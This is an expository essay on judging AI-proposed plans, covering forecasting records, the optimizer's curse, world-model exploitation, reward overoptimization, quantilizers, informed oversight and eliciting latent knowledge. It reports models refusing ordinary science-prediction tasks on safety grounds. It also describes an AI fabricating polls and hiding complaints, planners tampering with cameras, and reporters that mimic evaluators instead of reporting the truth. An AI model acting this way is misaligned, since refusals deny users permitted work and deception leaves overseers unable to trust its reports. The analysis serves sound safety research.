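Some of the best evidence on forecasting comes from Metaculus, a website that runs contests between AI systems and people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the professionals' probability for the actual outcome to the bots' probability for it. A 20-point lead therefore means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less.

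Four of the ten individual professionals still outscored every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, and people were in second and third. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

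Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another set of questions. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the matter, disputes how much the result means. Its *Not So Fast* points out that a database can largely answer some of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, whereas the company's clients ask about novel situations. The company also suspects that some AI systems do well by copying prediction market prices. The first objection is a good one for judging plans, because a novel plan has few precedents to look up.

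Most of these questions also concern what will happen, without assuming that anyone takes a particular action. An evaluator must compare what would happen if someone carried out the plan with what would happen otherwise. Only one of those two forecasts can be scored, so a good tournament record is only indirect evidence of skill at judging plans.

The tournaments also provide little evidence about long horizons. The questions in the spring 2026 round were all settled within about five months. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, found that their accuracy fell towards chance as the horizon approached about five years. Accuracy declines faster on some subjects than on others. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead, on subjects chosen because they change slowly. Specialists did better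 than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

Few other forecasts over ten years or more have been precise enough to score. No language model has a ten-year forecasting record, because none that could make such forecasts existed ten years ago. Testing today's models on older questions doesn't solve this, because their training data usually includes the outcomes.

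### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments give quicker answers and are closer to what an evaluator faces with a new medicine. *SciPredict* (2026) turned recent studies in physics, biology and chemistry into 405 prediction tasks. The language models tested were right about 20% of the time, and were no more accurate when they were confident. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on results they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% on those they considered most predictable.

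The experts' awareness of their own limits is valuable in a long chain because an evaluator can accept the predictions they are confident in and spend the laboratory budget testing the other links. If a forecaster is equally confident about every link, the evaluator can't use that confidence to decide which ones to test.

The test dates from April 2026, and models have improved since. A newer collection, *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), hides each experiment's result until the model has committed to a prediction, so models cannot recall the answer from their training data. Two of the strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly on tasks in chemistry, biology and medicine. An evaluator who asked them for help with a new medicine might therefore get no forecast.

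Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors. *TasteVal* (2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine-learning experiments, given a description of each and the results of earlier ones in the same series. To find how much error was unavoidable, the study repeated 24 experiments nine times each, changing only the random numbers used in training. It estimated that chance alone causes an average error of at least 0.21 times the typical change in score from one experiment to the next.

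### A measured success rate for one step

Laboratories can measure the fourth link in the medicine example, how often AI-designed proteins bind their targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, tested GPT-6.2 on designing small proteins for five targets and reports evidence of binding for all five. Specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected the candidates. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. The report compares this with 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, but the two figures come from separate experiments.

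Results varied widely around the average. *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, lists 18 successes for one target and only one for another. The success rate was much higher when the model started from something that already worked. When it redesigned the binding loops of small antibodies, 128 of 182 versions bound (70%). For fragments of five antibodies used as medicines, 179 of 272 redesigned versions still bound (66%). So the reliability of a single link can vary more than sixfold depending on how far a design departs from a known one.

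Anthropic's results with its Claude models were just as uneven. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound their targets. One model had a 40% success rate against a protein called RBX1, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in a competition, but none of the 90 designs for another protein bound it. Against a third target, a less capable model succeeded and the stronger one failed, and Anthropic was not sure why.

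A success rate of 11% is quite good if someone can test the designs. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, twenty designs give a 90% chance that at least one will bind, and the laboratory can discard the rest. But if nobody can test the designs before going ahead, a plan that depends on one of them has at most an 11% chance of working as intended, even if every other step is certain to succeed. Binding is also an early step, and developers still have to find out whether the protein is stable, safe and active in the body, and whether it binds only what it should.

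### Whether remote effects cancel out

A plan's effects continue long after anyone stops measuring them. If all of them count, predictions must cover the whole future, and it can seem that nobody has any idea whether one plan is better than another. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, and James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to judging actions by their consequences.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argues against a traditional reply that effects fade like ripples on a pond. Someone who helps an old lady across the road slightly delays other people, who delay others in turn. Sooner or later these delays change when a couple conceives, and so which child they have. Everything that child does, and everything that follows from it, is then partly an effect of helping the old lady.

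Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to answer another reply, that the good and bad remote effects balance. Suppose an action has n remote effects, each of which independently adds or subtracts one unit of value with equal probability. The total's average distance from zero grows with the square root of n. For 10,000 effects it is about 80 units, so the remote effects will almost certainly outweigh a foreseeable benefit of one unit.

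But they do cancel *in expectation*. Before the action, each effect is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the expected value of each effect, and of all 10,000 together, is zero. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might not helping her, and nobody has any reason to think either is more likely. An evaluator who compares expected values can therefore leave such effects out, even though they will probably determine which action turns out better.

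Lenman rejects this reasoning because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. The rule can produce contradictory probabilities, depending on how the possibilities are divided. If someone is about to take a book of unknown colour from a shelf, the probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten different colours. Greaves accepts that the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some narrower version must be true, since people rely on one when they reason about an unfamiliar coin or the results of a medical trial. It seems to her that such a version clearly applies to the remote effects of trivial acts, because every story about what helping might cause has an exact counterpart about not helping.

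Greaves finds other cases much harder. A charity that distributes mosquito nets against malaria saves children's lives, and the usual calculations of its value count only that benefit. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and the effect could be larger than the benefit to the children. Foreign funding of health services might also weaken governments' own efforts to provide them. The reasons on each side rest on different evidence about different mechanisms, so they are not symmetrical, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Greaves calls this *complex cluelessness*, and argues that no plausible principle requires people to give two sides equal probability merely because the argument between them is unsettled.

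The effects do not cancel unless their probabilities are equal. Suppose a plan has a foreseeable benefit of 1 and a remote effect of either +10 or −10. If the good effect has a probability of 50%, the plan's expected value is 1. If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 40% to 60%, the expected value can be anything from −1 to 3, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the plan is better than doing nothing.

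Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a set of probabilities instead of a single one. One possible rule would then permit an action unless some alternative does better under every probability in the set, so the evaluator could either approve the plan or reject it. A stricter rule would permit an action only if no alternative does better under any of the probabilities, which here rules out both approving and rejecting. She also takes seriously the sceptical view that people must settle on one probability and act on it.

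*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, her reason for ignoring remote effects fails even in the case of the old lady, and evaluators would need some other justification for leaving those effects out of their forecasts.

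## Why picking the best-looking plan makes its prediction less reliable

An AI system will usually compare many plans and propose the one with the best predicted outcome. The prediction for that plan is less trustworthy than the others, because a plan can rank first by being good or by being overrated, and in most cases both contribute.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its errors average out to zero. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let A be the plan with the highest forecast and B the plan that is really best. A's forecast is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its forecast minus its true value) is at least as large as B's.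 Which plan is B does not depend on the forecasts, so B's error averages zero. A's error must therefore average zero or more.

If the plans are equally good and the errors are independent, the top plan's forecast is too high by 0.56 standard deviations of the error when there are two plans, and by 1.54 when there are ten. The overestimate is smaller when the plans' true values differ. For three plans whose true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which replaced the original figure of 0.22. Shared errors also reduce the overestimate, because an error common to every forecast doesn't affect which plan comes first.

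### A hundred plans

Suppose an AI system compares 100 plans whose true values V come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The forecast for each plan is P = V + e, where e is an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

1. The forecasts vary more than the true values do. Their standard deviation is √(1 + σ²).
2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winning forecast therefore averages 2.51 × √(1 + σ²).
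3. True values account for a share 1/(1 + σ²) of the variance of the forecasts. With normal distributions, the same share of a high forecast is real on average, so the winner's true value averages its forecast divided by 1 + σ².

| Plans compared | Error (σ) | Winner's forecast | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 12.2 | 1.2 |

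A longer chain of opaque steps might produce an error of 3, since errors can build up. The winning plan's forecast is then more than twice as high as it is with an error of 1, while its true value is less than half as high. Comparing a hundred times as many plans raises the winner's forecast by another 4.3 but its true value by only 0.4.

Choosing the top plan still beats choosing at random, which would yield 0 on average. The blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) stresses that the problem is overvaluing the chosen plan, not choosing badly. Overvaluing it matters when the evaluator decides whether to carry out any plan at all. If carrying out a plan subtracts 2 from the value it yields, a plan with a forecast of 7.9 looks worthwhile but loses 1.2 on average. Builders who bid for contracts face the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the lowest bidder is often the one who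 most underestimated the cost.

### Searching a world model for its mistakes

The errors in this example are pure chance. A second, independent forecast of the winning plan would reveal them, because nobody chose the plan for its score in that forecast. It would not reveal an error that both forecasts share. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which no option is better than any other and models fitted to separate samples of data nearly agree, yet the chosen option still appears to offer a gain.

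Learned world models tend to have systematic errors of this kind. The models learn from examples of ordinary behaviour, but a planner selects actions only for their predicted results, whether or not they resemble those examples. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) explains that this leads the search into situations that the training data rarely or never covered, where the predictions can be badly wrong. If the errors favour a plan, it moves up the ranking. Researchers call this *model exploitation*, and a thorough search can produce it without any intention to deceive.

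A side effect that the model doesn't represent has a similar result. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise note in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that a learned model may have no way to represent some side effect, or may treat it as impossible. A plan that causes the damage then gets the same forecast as an equally quick plan that avoids it, and a better forecast than a slower plan that avoids it.

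Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often a longer search produces a worse plan. In one task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door into another room. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions in a learned world model, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates 300 more like them, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After every round, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator that stood in for the real world. The plan worked on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, even though its predicted result kept improving. When they extended the search to 60 rounds, success fell to 28%.

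On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real at round 10, but only 44% was real at round 20. By then, the planner was choosing between plans mostly on the basis of the model's mistakes.

The cause was a simple error in the training data. The pictures showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving one. The model passed the usual accuracy test but predicted only half the distance each action would move the agent, so the search chose actions that were too large. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, 82% of the final plans worked.

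Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the search had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The model's predictions were almost no help in identifying the failed plans. On Wall, the predicted result scored 0.51 at telling failed plans from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

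A check that compared predictions with actions did better. The researchers trained a small network to infer the total movement between two consecutive predicted states. The planner then penalized plans whose actions did not add up to that total. This raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without any correction to the data. The check only detects mismatches between a plan's actions and its predictions, so a wrong prediction that matches the actions could still pass.

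Developers can also remove such errors by letting plans fail and training the model on the failures. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner exploited a world model's prediction that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp missed. Retraining a second model on failed attempts raised success on hard problems from 67% to 85%. Developers can collect such failures safely in simulation, but they cannot injure patients to improve a model of the human body.

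Frequent correction also helps. On Wall, the agent succeeded 88% of the time when it used shorter searches and could make a second plan after seeing where the first one led. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found little difference between predicted and actual rewards in a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because its planner planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

How far a planner can safely look ahead depends on the accuracy of its world model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks one way of acting above another when in reality the order is reversed. The paper proves that if a planner can make arbitrarily small changes to how it acts, such a reversal exists in every model that does not already rank everything correctly, apart from trivial cases where all choices are equally good. The reversal may be too small to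 matter. So the paper also calculates a safe horizon, within which no reversal larger than ε can occur. If each step brings a reward between 0 and 1 and the model misplaces at most a share δ of the probability at each step, this horizon is:

H = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε at 1 and δ at 1%, that is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps would require δ to fall to 0.01%, so looking about ten times further ahead requires a model a hundred times more accurate. Like the simulation lemma, the formula helps only an evaluator who knows δ.

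### Optimizing against predicted approval

Reward models, which predict what human raters would prefer, have the same weakness. The best-known evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues used one reward model as a stand-in for real human preferences and trained other reward models on its judgements. As they optimized an AI system harder against the trained models, the stand-in's score for the system's outputs first rose and then fell. The rise was proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the system's outputs have moved from its original ones.

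Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how this depends on the amount of preference data. If the raters have made M comparisons, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Once K passes about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization gains nothing and may do harm. Collecting more data raises the limit very slowly. Doubling the achievable gain requires quadrupling log M, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

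Optimizing an imperfect score does not always make the outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the result depends on how the score's errors relate to the outputs that optimization favours. The size of the largest errors is especially important.

### When a few errors are enormous

Suppose again that true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that one plan has a forecast of 10. The plan might be worth 2 with an error of 8, or worth 0 with an error of 10. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the first explanation is about nine million times as likely as the second, because an error of 10 is so much rarer than an error of 8.

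Now suppose that the probability of a large error x falls only in proportion to 1/x³. An error of 10 is then about half as common as an error of 8. Plans worth 2 are much rarer than plans worth 0, so a plan with a forecast of 10 is about four times as likely to be worth 0 as 2, and the extreme forecast is mostly evidence of an extreme error.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what this does to selection. If the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have sufficiently thinner tails, then under some technical conditions

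E[V | P ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞

A plan chosen for an extremely high forecast is on average no better than a plan chosen at random. If the forecast errors have thin enough tails and the true values have no upper limit, the chosen plan's average value instead grows without limit as the forecast rises.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (*Whether or Where?*, 2026) simulated choosing the best-looking of up to 512 options whose true values were bounded. With normally distributed errors, comparing more options kept improving the choice. With errors whose tails fall off exponentially, the improvement levelled off. With the heaviest-tailed errors, the choice improved up to a certain number of options and then got worse.

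Gui and colleagues and *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) both show that normally distributed errors can also do damage if they are larger for bad options than for good ones. Suppose 50 familiar plans are each worth +1, with forecast errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and 50 novel plans are each worth −1, with a standard deviation of 3. The highest forecast for a familiar plan will be about 3.2, and the highest for a novel plan about 5.7. The evaluator will usually pick a novel plan and lose 1, whereas a random choice would break even on average.

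Existing reward models seem to do better than the worst case. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found scores consistent with thin tails, though they doubted that the models' errors were independent of true quality. Gui and colleagues tested reward models on sets of 32 answers to problems with checkable solutions. Choosing from more answers rarely led to a worse choice, and did so only on coding tasks. They also proved that good results with sets of one size don't guarantee good results with larger sets.

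Forecasts of real plans may have heavier tails than these scores. A forecast often multiplies uncertain quantities, such as the number of patients, the share who respond and the benefit to each. The errors then multiply too, and the combined error tends towards a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. True values can be heavy-tailed for the same reason, and if their tails are heavier than those of the errors, an extraordinary forecast may be credible.

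### Shrinking forecasts and penalizing uncertainty

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each forecast with a *prior*, a view of how good such plans usually are. If true values have mean m and standard deviation τ, and everything is normally distributed, the corrected forecast is:

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (P − m)

In the example of 100 plans, this turns 7.9 into 0.8, the correct average. The ranking stays the same if every forecast is equally uncertain, but it can change if some are more uncertain than others. For example, a forecast of 3 with an error of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a forecast of 7 with an error of 3 shrinks to 0.7.

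Ben-Haim notes that the difficulty is obtaining these distributions. An evaluator who thinks σ is 1 when it is really 3 will correct 7.9 to 4.0, which is still five times too high. The owner of a café chain could estimate σ from how earlier forecasts of price cuts turned out. For a new kind of medicine, there may be no earlier forecasts to use.

Evaluators can also make *pessimistic estimates* by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

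P − h × σ

This is the lowest value the plan could have if its error is at most h times σ. With h = 1, the forecasts of 3 and 7 give scores of 2 and 4, so the uncertain plan wins. The plans tie at h = 2, and at h = 3 the safer plan wins, 0 to −2. The formula does not determine which h is right.

Developers often estimate σ by training several world models and measuring how much their predictions differ. Tian and colleagues tried this on Wall with five models, and success rose from 39% to 61%. But models trained on the same faulty data can all make the same mistake, which this measure would miss. Pessimism also rules out some good plans. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, observes that restricting a planner to the region where its model is reliable gives up any improvement available outside it. Similarly, a heavy penalty for uncertainty would count against most new medicines, because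 their effects are still uncertain.

### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a less aggressive way to choose plans, called the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a trusted distribution D, such as the plans that competent people would come up with, weighted by how likely people are to choose each one. It ranks these plans by their predicted outcomes, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random, using the same weights.

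No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D. If c(a) is the harm from plan a, and is never negative, then the expected harm under the quantilizer's distribution Q is limited:

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)/q × c(a) = E_D[c]/q

Suppose plans from D cause £1,000 of unforeseen harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then causes at most £10,000 of unforeseen harm on average. This bound doesn't depend on the forecasts, so it holds however wrong the world model is.

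This guarantee depends on choosing the plan at random. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a system that maximizes its forecast minus a penalty for unusual plans still tends to pick one plan, and all the harm could be in that plan.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) placed agents on a grid with one to four squares worth 0.9 and one that appeared to be worth 1 but was worth nothing. Standard reinforcement learning could not overcome the false reward, while quantilizing helped. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared methods on three simple games with misleading scores. Quantilizers beat full optimization in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

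When the forecasts are good, quantilizers gain less than picking the best-looking plan does. In the earlier example, a random pick from the top tenth has about 70% of the true value of the best-looking of 100 plans. Quantilizers also cannot propose anything that D never produces. Their limit on harm can be too loose for catastrophes, since q = 0.01 could turn a one-in-a-million chance into one in ten thousand. Repeated use loosens the limit further, because ten successive choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails, and raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from.

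The guarantee also covers only harm. Carey considers hidden effects that can be arbitrarily good or bad but have an acceptable average under D. A quantilizer might then discard the plans whose hidden benefits offset the harm from the rest. Only copying D exactly keeps a guarantee on overall results, and that makes no use of the forecasts.

When nobody knows how wrong the world model is, shrinking and penalties no longer offer protection, because both depend on σ. The quantilizer's limit on harm still holds if the evaluator knows from experience roughly how much harm plans from D cause. A café owner might know this, because many cafés have changed their prices. For a DNA sequence unlike any earlier medicine, nobody has a trusted source of similar plans whose average harm is known.

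## When the AI knows about a harm that the evaluator cannot see

Suppose an AI system designs a medicine that will damage some patients' hearts. The system may foresee the damage and warn the evaluator, who can then weigh it against the benefits. It may foresee the damage without the evaluator learning of it. Or perhaps nobody foresees the damage, and it stays unknown until it appears in an experiment or a patient.

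The AI system's knowledge is most valuable to an evaluator when only the system foresees the harm. In the earlier calculation, the evaluator approved a harmful medicine because they thought it would injure one patient in a hundred, when it would injure one in ten. If the AI system knew the true rate, the evaluator could avoid this mistake without understanding the biology. They would need only the system's predicted injury rate, provided the system reported what it actually predicted.

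Shah and colleagues propose a principle for such cases called *informed oversight*. If an overseer knew everything an AI system knew when it produced an output, and was always right about which outputs to endorse, the overseer could rule out harm that the system knowingly causes against its developers' wishes. For example, if a plan has harmful side effects, the overseer can ask the system to describe the main ones. The system either answers honestly or decides to hide them, and an overseer who could read its internal processing would find that decision.

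Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include information that the system cannot put into words but that someone could extract from its internal activity, much as a person can have a bias without being aware of it. A harm can therefore stay hidden even when the system is not being deceitful. They also describe a deceitful case, in which an AI system designs a city where every neighbourhood has the same layout. The system knows that most people would dislike the plan but believes they would agree if they knew better, so it fabricates polls and hides complaints.

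It is hard for an overseer to always be right about what to endorse, even with all the facts. Shah and colleagues therefore set a more modest research goal, *amplified oversight*. For each output, the aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the system's reasons for it and had unlimited time to reflect. Shah and colleagues say they don't know whether informed oversight will work in practice.

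Even perfect informed oversight would miss harms that the AI system does not foresee, such as the new compound with unexpected destructive properties. Sometimes another person has the missing information. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. An evaluator would learn more about that risk from the maintenance crew than from the AI system.

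### The diamond and the camera

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked how developers could train an AI system to report things it knows that people cannot observe. They wrote for the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation. Their example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves. An AI system chooses how to operate the building's machinery:

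1. A *predictor* takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next.
2. People judge how good the predicted footage looks for many sequences, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. A planner searches for a sequence whose predicted footage will look good to people.
4. The vault carries out that sequence.

People judge the footage because many of the action sequences are too complicated for them to follow. But footage of a diamond on its pedestal could mean that the diamond is safe, that a thief has swapped it for a fake, or that someone has tampered with the camera. The people judging can't tell these cases apart, so the planner may choose a sequence that leads to any of them.

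The planner that Tian and colleagues tested failed because it exploited its world model's mistakes. The SmartVault can fail even if its predictor correctly predicts exactly what the camera will show. Similarly, if an AI system chose medicine designs by their predicted results in a one-year trial, it could accurately predict excellent results for a medicine that harms patients in the third year.

Installing more cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues approve of this but doubt it would be enough against a sufficiently sophisticated system. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system. Developers could avoid the risk by not building systems that choose plans by their predicted results when people cannot understand the plans. But if such systems turn out to be very effective, someone may build them anyway.

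Another approach is to use the predictor's own information. To predict what the camera will show after a plan tampers with it, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. If people could get an answer from the predictor about whether the diamond is really there, they could reject any plan for which the answer is "no", without needing to know how the tampering works or whether the system meant to deceive them.

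This reasoning applies only to facts that affect what the model has to predict. A model that forecasts one-year trial results has to represent whatever causes those results. If damage appears in the third year with no sign of it in the first, the model may never have represented it, in which case no question could reveal it.

### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano and colleagues attach a *reporter* to the predictor. The reporter uses the predictor's internal computations and learns to answer questions in ordinary language. People can train it only on situations they are sure about, so they use scenes in which a weaker AI system operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly when tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

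Two very different reporters could come out of this training. The *direct translator* finds out what the predictor believes and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer. Their answers to the question "Is the diamond there?" differ only when people are fooled:

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
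|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | Yes | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | No | "No" | "Yes" |

A small calculation shows why more training data of the same kind would not help. Let r be 1 if the diamond is really there and 0 if it is not. Let b be 1 if a person watching would believe it is there and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reporter's answer is

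w₁ × r + w₂ × b

with 1 meaning "yes" and 0 meaning "no". In every training example r equals b, so any weights that add up to 1 give the right answers. The direct translator has weights of 1 and 0, and the human simulator has weights of 0 and 1. In an undetectable theft, r is 0 and b is 1, so the answer is w₂, which the training data leave undetermined.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a general condition for linear cases like this one. Suppose people judge correctly only the situations they understand. Those judgements determine the correct judgement of every other situation if and only if each one's features are a weighted sum of the features of situations people understand. An undetectable theft has features (0, 1), which no weighted sum of (1, 1) and (0, 0) can produce.

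In the calculation, one correctly labelled undetectable theft would be enough to fix the weights, but the labeller would have to know that the footage was false. Developers could stage a theft and label it themselves. The reporter might then learn to predict what a labeller with inside knowledge would say, and still be wrong about thefts that fool everyone. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to enrich the training data and argue that none solves the problem.

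Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse because a human simulator reproduces them and so fits the data better than a direct translator, which is penalized for giving the true answer.

One reason for optimism is that the predictor has already computed what is going on, so translating the result may be the most natural way to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they want a training method that works in the worst case. By their standard, a method fails if they can describe a plausible situation in which it produces a human simulator. They wrote in December 2021 that they hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard.

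Even a reporter that is trying to be honest may have difficulty translating the predictor's representations into human concepts. The predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag". That translation is easy, but it may be much harder to translate the representations of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Shah and colleagues credit AlphaFold with an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's, and some of what it represents may have no equivalent in a biologist's vocabulary.

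### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) turned the argument about the two reporters into a theorem. It uses *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect facts about the world, an AI system's decisions and the reward it receives. An arrow into a decision means that the system has that information when it decides. An arrow into the reward means that the reward depends directly on that fact or decision.

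The main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody has measured sunshine, but it affects the measurements, so the system can make a good guess about it. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements and from the measurements to the system's answer. It has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers cannot check an answer against something they did not observe.

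Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the system's best guess. If Y is the fact in question and o is what the system observes, the answer y is honest when

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o)

for every alternative y′, using the system's own probabilities. A football referee who trusts a linesman with a 99% accuracy rate will occasionally make an honest call that is false. But if a system's observations are enough to determine the answer and the system is capable enough, its honest answers are also the truthful ones. Developers can then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers.

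The difficulty is what the system does in situations that training did not cover. Friedl and colleagues define an *evaluation simulator* as a system that gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe. The human simulator is one example. They prove two results about it:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator.
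- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. This holds for any training method that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training.

They illustrate the second result with an AI system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label is right. A system that predicts whether the code works gets a perfect score in training, and so does one that predicts what the engineer would say. The two systems differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. Training performance alone therefore gives no reason to choose the honest one.

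So even perfect feedback on a system's behaviour cannot guarantee honesty. The theorem shows that training can produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is.

Several of the assumptions give the developers advantages that real evaluators of a new medicine do not have. Under these assumptions, the developers and the AI system divide the world into the same variables, so nothing has to be translated between them, and every question refers clearly to one of these variables. The evaluator even has a correct model of the world and lacks only some observations.

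The definition of honesty is also too weak for judging many plans, because it requires only the most likely answer. If a system thinks a plan has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, its honest answer to "Will this cause a disaster?" is "no", but an evaluator needs the probability. *Proper scoring rules*, which are formulas that reward forecasters most on average when they report the probabilities they believe, can encourage accurate reports. But evaluators can apply them only after finding out what happened, which is too late for a disaster ten years away. Friedl and colleagues also point out that such rules reward honesty in the situations where someone hands out the reward. Eliciting latent knowledge requires training a system that stays honest when nobody is rewarding it.

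### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only to indifferent methods, so developers could instead look inside systems and choose one whose answers depend on its beliefs about the diamond rather than its beliefs about the people watching. Friedl and colleagues suggest training models with feedback from tools that read their internal activity.

Training might also favour honest systems even if no one inspects their internals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. If honest reporting is simpler than simulating an evaluator, networks may learn it first. The paper also cites experiments from 2023 in which strong models trained on weaker models' labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors. Errors that follow a simple pattern, such as rewarding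 agreement, are the hardest to avoid because the pattern is easy to learn.

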